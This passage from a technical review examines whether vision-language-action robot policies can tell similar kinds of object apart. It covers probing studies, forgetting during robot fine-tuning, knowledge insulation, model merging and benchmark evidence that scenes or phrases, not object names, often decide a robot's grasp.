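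Accuracy depends on the form of the question. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 89.6% of true-or-false questions about the same aircraft. If a robot's software asked a model with that accuracy "Is this the fire engine?" about each of three toy vehicles, the model would get all three answers right only 72% of the time, assuming independent errors. Asking which of the three is the fire engine should work better, because the model can compare them.

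A misleading hint lowers a model's accuracy more than a blurred picture does. When Yu and colleagues added a remark that the bird seemed to be another species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about birds dropped from 71% to 29%. If a robot's planner passes on a wrong guess about an object, it could mislead the next model in the same way.

Shape remains a weak point. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the colours of a bird's parts in 61% of cases, up from 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their patterns in 65%, up from 56%. It identified their shapes in 47%, slightly less than the older model's 49%. That could matter when a robot has to tell a red toy bus from a red toy fire engine, which differ mainly in shape, although a toy's shape is easier to see than that of a wing or a bill.

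### What the model registers and what it answers

A model may encode the difference between two kinds of object and still give the wrong answer. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at three points inside VLMs: after the image network, after the layer that converts its output for the language model, and at the output of the language model. They compared the probes' accuracy with that of the written answers. The table shows the percentage correct for LLaVA-NeXT, an open model from 2024.

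| Task and size of the language model | Probe after image network | Probe after conversion | Probe at language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 7 billion parameters | 97 | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| Dog breeds, 7 billion parameters | 90 | 87 | 38 | 31 |
| Dog breeds, 34 billion parameters | 91 | 87 | 51 | 49 |

The model detected the breed but mostly could not name it. A larger language model narrowed this gap, but most of it remained. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the cause is the data used to train the image and language parts to work together, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's examples at that stage were about dog breeds.

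Probe scores can overstate a VLM's ability to name breeds, because a probe learns the names from labelled pictures, while the VLM must have learned them already. A high score shows that the model represents pictures of two breeds differently, but not that it has learned the breeds' names.

The VLMs in that study date from 2021 to 2024, and the gap has since narrowed for familiar kinds. On Yu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5 identified 69% of dog breeds and Qwen2.5-VL identified 97%. The gap remains for unfamiliar material, such as aircraft photographed from above. A probe on Qwen3-VL separated 27 aircraft types in these photographs with 96% accuracy, but the model answered only 71% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly.

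On ordinary photographs of aircraft, however, the model did better than the probe. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of the questions correctly, while a probe reached only 62%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model's visual features are too weak for these photographs. That seems doubtful, because the model cannot base its answers on details that its features lack. The probe had to choose among 100 variants, whereas the model's questions listed the candidates.

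Their experiments on vague captions are more convincing. LLaVA learns the conversion step from pictures with captions that are often less specific than the pictures themselves. On car models, a probe scored 87.6% before this step and 83.9% after it. When the researchers retrained the step with text that named the specific kind, the score after it rose to 85.6%. For dog breeds, the corresponding scores were 81.2%, 78.1% and 80.7%. After further fine-tuning, the written answers scored about one percentage point higher in each case. Vague captions do some damage at this stage, but much less than coarse labels did to some of the image classifiers in the previous section.

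### Knowing that a fire engine is a vehicle

In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested whether VLMs can move between names like "fire engine", "truck" and "vehicle" as easily as people do. They asked roughly a million four-choice questions covering every level of several classifications, and counted how often a model chose the right specific name and how often it was right at every level. They also asked the questions with the specific name in place of the picture.

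| Model and collection | Specific name right | Every level right | Every level right, name given in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, birds | 65.5 | 43.8 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ImageNet animals | 80.0 | 56.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, man-made objects | 85.2 | 16.5 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o, birds | 87.3 | 82.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o, ImageNet animals | 85.5 | 67.7 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o, man-made objects | 86.1 | 27.6 | 42.3 |

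Even when told the species, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed only 64% of birds correctly at every level. Linear probes on the model's visual signals did better than its answers, even at the last layer of the language model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language model is what limits open VLMs here. They do not extend this conclusion to GPT-4o, which almost never misplaced birds when given the name as text.

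Tan and colleagues' probe result differs from the finding by Chandhok and colleagues that most information about breeds was lost by the time the language model produced its output. Tan and colleagues tested a different model and read only the signals at the image's positions. The distinction between kinds may remain at those positions without reaching the words of the answer.

Faulty questions may explain why models that can name a specific man-made object score poorly when asked for its broader category. GPT-4o also scored only 42% when it was given the object's name in text, after scoring between 90% and 99% on animals. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, left out the ImageNet questions for this reason. One of them offers "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" for a desktop computer and accepts only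 "machine".

Their own experiment shows that training can draw out more knowledge than these scores suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 38,000 pictures of plants to identify each plant from the broadest group down to the species, and then to use its identification to answer the question. Its accuracy on plant species rose from 42% to 74%. On animals, which this training did not include, its accuracy rose from 41% to 61%, above the 54% of the 72-billion-parameter version. The plant pictures could not have taught it the names of animals, so it must have learned many of them earlier.

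For a robot, a gap in this knowledge matters when the request names a broader or narrower category than the label does. For example, a model needs to know that a fire engine is a vehicle to put all the vehicles in a box, but not to fetch the fire engine.

### Looking up what the model does not know

A model that can't identify a specific kind of object could search for it. *FIKA-BENCH* (Li and Peng, 2026) tested this on 311 pictures of products, plants, vehicles, landmarks and other things, with questions such as which model of car a picture shows. Answers that named only the broader category counted as wrong. The best system, Kimi K2.6, got 25.1% right without tools.

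That figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary objects, because Li and Peng deliberately collected pictures that strong models get wrong. Their selection process is more informative. They began with 911 specific classes of aircraft, cars, dogs, flowers and food, and asked a model with 8 billion parameters to name them without a list of options. It did badly on 282. They then tried GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash on the difficult classes, and only 52 remained below their limit of 40% accuracy. So for most of the 911 classes, at least one of these models could name the kind reasonably often.

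Tools helped little with the remaining pictures. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 18.3% alone and 19.0% as an agent that could search and inspect images, a difference of two pictures. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 9.0% to 13.8% in one agent framework and fell to 8.4% in another. In agents built on this smaller model, more than half of the errors came from finding the wrong thing or misjudging the picture, and finding pictures of two candidates helps little if an agent cannot see how they differ.

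The Qwen3.5 agent did better with a more specific tool, a skill for looking up the registration marks painted on many of the aircraft. It identified 15 of 43 aircraft instead of 9. A robot could look up the printing on a packet in the same way, but a toy fire engine seldom has anything on it to look up.

### How much of the robot's error starts in the VLM

For common kinds with ordinary names, the VLM probably causes a minority of wrong choices. Aircraft variants are harder to tell apart than a bus and a fire engine, yet the better open models are wrong only about 5% to 15% of the time when choosing the variant from a list. The robots described earlier made mistakes far more often on simpler distinctions such as colour and size. The VLM also caused only a small share of the failures in the modular system TiPToP.

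The VLM accounts for more of these failures as the kinds become rarer or more alike. If someone asks for one of two closely related species, or for one version of a product, a small open model may do little better than guessing. VLAs usually start from such models, as π0.7 did, because a robot has to act quickly. The scores of the largest models therefore overstate how well a robot's own VLM can distinguish specific kinds.

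A VLA uses the VLM's internal signals rather than its similarity scores or written answers, so it is more likely to have access to the distinction between kinds of object in the same category, unless robot training has weakened that knowledge.

Before training the robot, engineers can check whether the original VLM can tell the toys apart. They can photograph the toys on the tray, ask the VLM which one is the fire engine, and repeat the question for the bus and the car with the toys in different places. If the VLM identifies the right toy each time, but the finished robot still brings the bus when asked for the fire engine, the fault arose after the original VLM was trained.

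## What robot training does to knowledge of object kinds

When a robot mixes up toys that its original VLM could tell apart, either robot training weakened the distinction, or it remains in the network but no longer affects the robot's movement. Recent studies find signs of both, but most test general knowledge, colour or lookalike objects. Only a few come close to testing kinds within one category.

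### Why an unused distinction can fade

If no demonstration has two vehicles on the same tray, a network can predict every recorded movement without distinguishing a fire engine from a bus. Let *c* be the strength of that distinction in the VLM's internal signals, and let *A* be the loss on the movements. A training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of *A*, so it changes the distinction by about

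Δ*c* ≈ −η ∇*c* · ∇*A*

Robot training usually changes the weights that encode the distinction between kinds of object in the same category, because the network also uses those weights for other things. If the movements being trained depend on the distinction, training strengthens it whenever it becomes too weak. If they don't, the distinction can grow stronger or weaker, and nothing in the training loss corrects the change. When a network loses earlier abilities this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

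VLA training makes large drifts likely. The action expert usually starts with random weights, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that adding one can damage the VLM's knowledge. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) notes that training the expert also takes many steps. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) blame the mismatch between web data and robot data.

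The damage is obvious when a fine-tuned model has to write. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on robot data alone and then tested it on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random answers would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and may still have recognised the objects. A robot doesn't need to write, so such tests can overstate the damage.

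In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, with Prismatic, the vision-language model it came from. They showed both models pictures of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether each object was there, and mapped the middle-layer embeddings of the object's name. The three names formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. Cup, bottle and knife are basic-level kinds, so this overlap comes close to a merging of kinds, although the map was two-dimensional and such maps can exaggerate overlap.

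The same researchers asked OpenVLA to put a carrot on the board showing a named colour, shape, arrow or sign. It did much worse than Prismatic, which answered in words, on nearly everything except colour. They suggest that colour survived because robot demonstrations use it. If so, training on demonstrations that mostly vary colour would preserve a model's ability to tell a red block from a blue one but weaken its ability to tell a bus from a fire engine.

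### Answering by placing a cube

In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of knowledge with Act2Answer, which turns questions from existing VLM benchmarks into short tasks in a simulator. The robot faces two pictures on a table and gets an instruction such as "Put the cube on the picture of sheep". The movement is always much the same, so a robot that succeeds on one subject and fails on another probably lacks usable knowledge of the second subject rather than skill.

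The test has 1,720 questions in 12 areas. The robot gets each question twice, with the pictures swapped, so a robot that always chooses the same side scores 50%. In most areas, scores between about 44% and 56% could be chance. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the cube ended up on the correct picture. Prismatic cannot control a robot, so its column gives the percentage of correct written answers.

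| Knowledge area | Prismatic (written) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 49 | 83 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 58 | 37 |
| Attributes | 59 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 63 |
| States, such as dry or wet | 61 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
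| Emotions | 82 | 48 | 51 | 47 | 53 | 63 | 72 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| Clock times | 96 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 77 |
| Public information signs | 75 | 49 | 46 | 51 | 54 | 64 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 48 | 57 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 38 | 55 | 52 | 68 | 94 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 | 45 | 49 | 58 | 56 | 77 |

All six VLAs did well on colour, which shows they could carry out the task. Five also beat chance on shape. Magma scored 59% or more in eight of the other ten areas, and Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 did so in three (emotions, public information signs and celebrities). The other four VLAs scored 58% or less in all ten.

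The questions about living things are the closest to a test of object kinds. They ask for an animal or plant, or for something living rather than non-living, and many can be answered with basic-level knowledge, such as recognizing a sheep without knowing its breed. OpenVLA scored 52%, compared with 82% for Prismatic. SpatialVLA's 49% partly reflects a preference for one side, since it scored 67% in one arrangement and 32% in the other.

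The results for π0 are weaker evidence of forgetting. PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 was built on, scored close to 50% in every area, including 47% on colour, where π0 reached 86%. PaliGemma's scores were presumably low because of the form of the questions, so they don't measure the knowledge the model had before robot training.

Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1 learned from image-text data and robot data together, and they average 72%, 62% and 56% over the 12 areas. SpatialVLA, which learned mostly from robot data, also averages 56%. Mixed training may explain Magma's results. Two of the three models trained this way have higher averages than SpatialVLA, but the models differ in many other ways.

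After further fine-tuning on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations, OpenVLA's score fell from 89% to 82% on colour and from 52% to 45% on living things.

To see whether the knowledge was still in the networks, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to predict which picture was correct. The probes covered attributes, states, emotions and counting, but not living things. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer in the backbone (the part that comes from the VLM) and the best layer in the part that produces the action. This comparison also includes SmolVLA.

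| Model | Best backbone layer | Best action layer |
|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| OpenVLA | 68.7 | 64.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| SmolVLA | 63.2 | 57.7 |

In π0, most of the signal disappears before the action layers. Even its 55.4% score may be noise, because the best of many layers will usually score a little above 50% by luck. OpenVLA's signal weakens much less. A probe of its action layers identified the correct picture about 65% of the time, but the robot chose correctly in only 49% of attempts in the same four areas. OpenVLA therefore seems to have had some knowledge that its movements didn't reflect. The researchers did not probe the original VLMs, so it is unclear how much stronger the signal was before robot training.

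### The right answer and the wrong block

*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a robot chooses the right object separately from whether it can grip one. A simulated robot gets a multiple-choice question in arithmetic or general knowledge and has to pick up the block that stands for the correct answer, out of four or ten. The researchers fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations of this task and tested them on new questions. They repeated the test for two of the models with everyday objects, such as toy cars, playing cards and shoes, instead of blocks.

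| Policy and objects | Grasped any candidate | Succeeded with the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, blocks | 99.7% | 21.8% |
| π0.5, everyday objects | 96.8% | 21.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, blocks | 98.1% | 12.6% |
| GR00T N1.7, everyday objects | 97.0% | 12.4% |

Half of the tests offer four choices and half offer ten, so a robot that always grasped an object at random would be right 17.5% of the time on average. After a correction for failed grasps, three of the nine VLAs did slightly better than chance on average and six did worse. The best, π0.5, scored only 5.2 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect choice.

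The benchmark doesn't measure how often robots treat different kinds of object as the same, because its questions are far harder than a request for the fire engine and its toy cars only stood for answers. Training a model to write out its solution before moving raised the average success rate on the benchmark from 10.7% to 16.0%. But in 90% of the arithmetic failures where the model grasped a block, it had written the correct solution and still took the wrong block. A robot could similarly identify the fire engine correctly in writing and then pick up the bus.

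### Lookalikes, small models and small images

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a benchmark that includes a test with lookalikes. Three VLAs learned to pack a fruit lunch, and the researchers then replaced the red apple with a red block in the same place. The VLAs often grasped the block, but π0.5 refused it in 85% of trials. Because an apple and a block belong to different categories, this tests whether a robot relies on colour and position, not whether it can tell kinds of fruit apart.

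π0.5 did less well in clutter. In another task, the robots had to clear rubbish such as cans and crumpled napkins from a desk without taking useful things such as a computer mouse. The researchers measured the distractor grasp rate, the share of grasp attempts aimed at objects the robot should have left alone. In new layouts, the rate was substantial for all three policies. This again tests a broad distinction, between rubbish and useful objects.

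In one of the three, GR00T N1.6, the researchers froze the VLM during training on these tasks because they had found that updating the whole model caused severe forgetting. GR00T N1.6 still grasped distractors, so protecting a VLM's knowledge during the last stage of training is not enough if the policy can choose objects by colour or position.

Forgetting may not be the only cause. To run quickly, VLAs use small models and small images, and the researchers measured how much each lowers performance. They tested versions of the VLM InternVL-3.5 on RefSpatial, in which a model has to point to the place a phrase describes.

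| Version | RefSpatial score |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.5 |
| 2 billion parameters | 6.0 |
| 2 billion parameters, further training on image-text and robot data | 29.5 |
| The same, with a single image 224 pixels wide | 7.5 |

RefSpatial measures spatial reference, not knowledge of kinds, so the drop from 27.5 to 6.0 doesn't mean that the smaller model confuses fire engines with buses. The recovery to 29.5 doesn't show that the model regained something it had forgotten either, because the added data included about 7.5 million examples of locating things in images, which is close to what RefSpatial tests.

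Small images could also make it harder to recognise an object's kind if the object is small. When a camera image 224 pixels wide shows a metre of table, a toy 5 cm long covers about 11 pixels, which may be too few to show a ladder on its roof. Image size matters less when objects fill more of the image. Most VLMs did as well with images 224 pixels wide as with larger ones on Act2Answer, which excludes questions with very small details.

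### Mixing pictures and text into robot training

Engineers can try to prevent forgetting by continuing to train the VLM on images and text while it learns from demonstrations. This adds a loss *V* that depends on the old knowledge, so the change in the distinction becomes

Δ*c* ≈ −η ∇*c* · (∇*A* + ∇*V*)

If the added questions require the model to tell buses from fire engines, *V* rises when that distinction weakens, and training restores it. Pictures captioned "a vehicle" would not preserve the distinction.

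The best evidence that this helps robots comes from a controlled comparison in the BeTTER study. On CALVIN, a simulated test in an unfamiliar setting, a policy trained on both kinds of data completed an average of 4.09 out of five tasks in a row, while one trained only on robot data completed 3.86. On the more predictable LIBERO tasks, both succeeded in 96% to 97% of attempts, so testing on LIBERO alone would have shown almost no benefit. The mixed training ran for the same number of steps but used 24 processors instead of 16.

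Other attempts failed. Yu, Lian and colleagues trained VLMs on equal parts robot data and general image-text data, but the models still lost much of their ability to answer questions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues added questions about videos of robot tasks to the training data, and the average success rate on their benchmark fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. The videos may not have helped because they had little to do with arithmetic or general knowledge. For a robot that has to tell toys apart, the most relevant training data would be pictures of similar objects labeled with their specific names.

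The remedies for forgetting also need testing by people other than their developers. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) surveyed 232 works on reusing knowledge in robots and found no independent replication that met its definition.

### Shielding the VLM from the action expert

Freezing the VLM would keep its knowledge intact, but *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies with a frozen VLM performed badly and in one case scored 0%. The VLM had not been trained on robot data, and its representations lacked information needed for the movements.

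Their alternative, knowledge insulation, lets the VLM learn about movement in a format closer to text. Software converts each recorded movement into a short string of symbols, and the VLM learns to predict them. At the same time, the action expert learns to turn the VLM's internal signals into smooth movement, but its errors change only its own weights. If *E* is the expert's loss and *D* is the loss on the symbols, ordinary joint training changes the distinction by

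Δ*c* ≈ −η ∇*c* · (∇*E* + ∇*D* + ∇*V*)

and insulation removes ∇*E*. The expert still reads the same signals. As *FineART* (2026) explains, insulation changes which weights the training adjusts and not what the model computes. The VLM can still forget, because learning the symbols also changes its weights.

Driess and colleagues tested this on real robots. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 grasped a piece of rubbish instead, whereas the insulated policy took the spoon. Insulation also made the robot follow requests better when it put household items into a drawer in an unfamiliar room. A policy without insulation could also follow requests well if its training included image-text data, so the two measures partly substitute for each other. The image-text data was particularly important for objects that the robot had never handled. None of these tests was designed to compare kinds of object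 within one category.

Insulation adds about 20% to the computation in each training step, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to clear a table about as well. The insulated policy therefore reached that level with roughly a sixth of the computation. Driess and colleagues concede that even with a well-preserved VLM, the policy sometimes ignores the request, probably because of correlations in the training data.

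Insulation may help most with rare objects. *LabVLA* (2026) adopts it for laboratory robots on the grounds that the action expert's errors make a VLM worse at finding rare instruments. Such objects seldom appear in robot data, so training would do little to restore the VLM's ability to find them.

Yu, Lian and colleagues keep two copies of the VLM, one frozen and one that learns to control the robot while drawing on the frozen copy's signals. With Qwen3-VL, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55% to nearly 65%. The robot has to run both copies, which roughly doubles the size of its VLM. The tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, didn't require the robot to choose between similar kinds of object.

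Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues propose a safeguard that needs fewer resources, which is to keep the VLA's visual signals close to those of a frozen vision model during fine-tuning. This improved results in unfamiliar conditions by up to 10% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. When Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues tried a similar method on π0, its score on shapes rose from 49% to 56%, but its scores on emotions and attributes stayed at chance. Better recognition of shapes could help a robot pick the right toy vehicle, though the gain is small. Hancock and colleagues instead describe movements in ordinary words, so that robot data more closely resembles the VLM's earlier training data and fine-tuning needs to change the model only slightly.

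### Putting the VLM's knowledge back

If a VLA has already lost this knowledge, engineers can try to restore it from the original VLM. Simply averaging the two models' weights doesn't work. When Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tried this with π0-FAST, a relative of π0, in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, its success rate on LIBERO fell to zero even when the VLA's weights made up 70% of the average.

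Their own method undoes some of the changes and keeps others. For each layer, they subtract the VLM's weights *W* from the VLA's and split the difference into components by singular value decomposition. The merged layer is

*W*′ = *W* + Σₖ αₖ*s*ₖ*u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ

where αₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of component *k* to keep. If every αₖ is 0, the layer is the original VLM's, and if every αₖ is 1, it is the VLA's. The software adjusts these numbers until the merged model describes scenes much as the VLM does and moves much as the VLA does.

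| Model | General questions about pictures, % correct | Questions about attributes in robot scenes, % correct | Average success on LIBERO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (the original VLM) | 53.8 | 32.4 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Merged model | 48.7 | 19.5 | 90.2 |

Robot skill depended on many small changes. With only the 16 strongest components in each layer, the merged model described pictures well but never completed a robot task. It needed about 1,024 components to succeed more than 90% of the time.

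The method adjusts at most about 380,000 numbers and leaves the billions of original weights unchanged, so it takes far less computation than training a VLA again. It requires a VLM and a VLA with the same architecture, and Aissi and colleagues have tried it only in simulation and on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They also tested the model's answers and its actions separately. The merged model answers questions about pictures much better than π0.5 but is no more successful on LIBERO, so it may be able to name the fire engine without being any more likely to pick it up.

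## When a familiar scene or phrase decides the grasp

A VLA can retain everything its VLM learned about fire engines and buses and still grasp the bus when asked for the fire engine, because its training may never have required it to use that knowledge. If every demonstration in a scene ends at the same object, the camera image is enough to predict the movement, and the object's name adds no information. Such a robot does well until someone moves the object or asks for a different one, and then its mistakes can look like merging.

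### What a name adds once the robot has seen the scene

Information theory puts a limit on how much the words can help. Let *a* be the action, *o* the camera image and *l* the instruction, and let *H* measure uncertainty in bits. Once the robot has the image, the instruction tells it this much about the action:

*I*(*a*; *l* | *o*) = *H*(*a* | *o*) − *H*(*a* | *o*, *l*) ≤ *H*(*l* | *o*)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the request that remains after seeing the scene. If the scene fully determines the request, that uncertainty is zero and the words add no information. *APT* (2026) derives that a policy given only images can come within *H*(*l* | *o*) of the lowest loss achievable with both images and words. It also argues that training drifts towards the image-only solution because that solution is simpler and the action expert starts from random weights.

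The imbalance grows within each demonstration. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* points out that a recording supplies a new image and a new movement at every moment, but only one instruction for all of them. Once the arm is moving, the image also shows where it is heading, so the object's name adds even less information.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, turn this uncertainty into a measure of a dataset, which they call scene entropy:

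*H* = −Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₜ *p*(*t* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*t* | *s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the share of demonstrations that start from scene *s*, and *p*(*t* | *s*) is the share of those that carry out task *t*. The entropy is 0 if each scene has one task and log₂ *n* if each has *n* equally common tasks.

A robot may not learn to tell vehicles apart even when scene entropy is high. On the toy tray, the uncertainty about which object someone wants is the uncertainty about its category plus the uncertainty about its kind within that category. Only the uncertainty about kind rewards a network for distinguishing a fire engine from a bus.

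| Where the demonstrations end | Total, bits | Category | Kind within category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fire engine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine 95%, bus 5% | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Fire engine 50%, banana 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine, bus, car and banana equally often | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

If the fire engine and the banana are the target equally often in training, the network has to use the words to choose between them, but it can choose correctly even if it treats "fire engine" as meaning only "vehicle".

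### High scores without instructions

The LIBERO tasks show how well scene entropy predicts whether a policy needs instructions. Guo and colleagues calculated the entropy of LIBERO's four suites. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one policy with instructions and another without any. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took policies trained with instructions and tested them without any, including OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. The last four columns give success rates in percent.

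| Suite | Scene entropy, bits | Trained with instructions | Trained without | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 68.2 |
| Object | 0 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Long | 0.2 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 3.3 | 97.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that guesses the task is right about 10% of the time. All three policies without instructions scored almost exactly that. In the Object suite, a policy that had never received an instruction put the right grocery item in the basket in 99.6% of attempts, so a high score there is not evidence that a robot can tell salad dressing from ketchup.

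π0 is less clear. Its average success fell from 94.2% to 18.5% when Fang and colleagues removed the instruction. That need not mean that π0 uses the name to find the object, because an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar and could disrupt the movement.

Lian and colleagues see the same shortcut in BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real robot demonstrations. A policy trained on them without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one trained with instructions. The first loss is over 50% higher, so the instructions did help with that data, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

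### Nonsense, missing objects and other requests

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered tasks that policies had already learned. In one, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx" or a random string of letters. When the researchers removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there, the robot took the soup.

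The grasp at empty air suggests that the place decided the movement, though the last of these trials, seen alone, could suggest that the robot treats all groceries as interchangeable. These are single examples, but the success rates are consistent with them. Policies that succeed in over 90% of ordinary LIBERO tasks often had a success rate of zero when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. On the Goal suite with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

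Fang and colleagues kept the scenes the same and changed the request. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, uses counterfactual instructions, which ask for something feasible that the robot did not practise in that scene. They recorded whether the robot carried out the new request or the old task. The figures are percentages of attempts, and a robot can touch both objects in one attempt.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the training task's object | Completed the request | Completed the training task |
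|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

In one group of scenes, the researchers then removed the object used in the training task and repeated the new requests. On average, the three policies touched the requested object in 64% of attempts, up from 39%, and completed the task in 40%, up from 20%. Having fewer objects to choose from would help even a robot that guesses. But π0.5's success rate rose from 24% to 54%, so it already had much of the skill for the new requests and had been going to the familiar object instead.

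### Phrases that work as labels

If low scene entropy causes the problem, an obvious fix is to give each scene many tasks. Guo and colleagues did this in a simulator with 75 tasks, 50 demonstrations of each and only six starting set-ups. The scene entropy is 3.8 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally common tasks per scene. The requests distinguish objects by colour, size, shape and position, or specify a route or a condition, so none tests whether the robot picks the right kind of object.

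After nine policies trained on this data, the researchers scored how well each one chose the right object, place or action, separately from whether it completed the movement. π0.5 averaged 56% on this intent score with instructions and 12% without, so it had learned to depend on the words, but its grasp of their meaning was often shallow. In training, π0 and π0.5 learned to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball" and scored 98% and 99% on such requests. They had learned to link the phrase to a spot on the table, so when the researchers swapped the red ball with another, π0 fell to 0% and π0.5 to 46%.

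A new phrase for the same object caused similar trouble. One training request was for the "rightmost cube", which was red. In the test, the scene was the same, but the request was for the "red cube". The words "red" and "cube" had both appeared in training, but never together. On such recombined requests, π0.5's intent score fell from 100% to 32%.

A better VLM did not solve this. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the colours, objects and positions in one of these scenes, but a policy built on it scored 68% on the familiar requests there and 6% once objects had moved. Adding questions about pictures to the policy's training did not help. Lian and colleagues' method, which rewards a policy for movements that reveal which instruction it received, did not help either, although in their own tests it had raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55% to 67%.

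### Where the arm goes when the object has moved

The tests so far don't show whether a familiar scene or a familiar request sends the arm to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in six VLAs, using five LIBERO tasks in which the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested item and another item but kept the instruction the same. It recorded where the gripper first closed instead of counting successes. Five of the six policies closed the gripper at the requested item's old position in 796 of 800 attempts and never on the item itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed it on the moved item in 42 of 200 attempts.

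In this test, the scene and the instruction both point to the same old place. So the researchers restored the familiar scene and gave the instruction for another item in it, one that had stood somewhere else in its own training task. The arm could now go to three different places:

| Policy | Attempts | Place of the scene's usual task | Old place of the requested item | The requested item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
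| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The remaining attempts ended elsewhere. The first three policies follow what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut, in which the arm does what it usually does in that scene, whatever the request. The three π policies follow an instruction shortcut, in which the arm responds to the request but goes to where the named item used to be instead of where it is now. Emukpere and colleagues had found a similar link between names and places in their smaller set of objects.

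The π policies respond to language, but a robot running one will take the bus when asked for the fire engine if the bus is now where the fire engine used to be. A test that changes only the wording would not reveal this error.

### Seeing the right object and reaching for another

Zhang and colleagues next checked whether the policies could still locate a named object. These networks divide an image into patches and a sentence into pieces of words. Attention is how strongly each patch or word piece draws on the others. The researchers moved an object, then measured the attention from its name to the patches that showed it.

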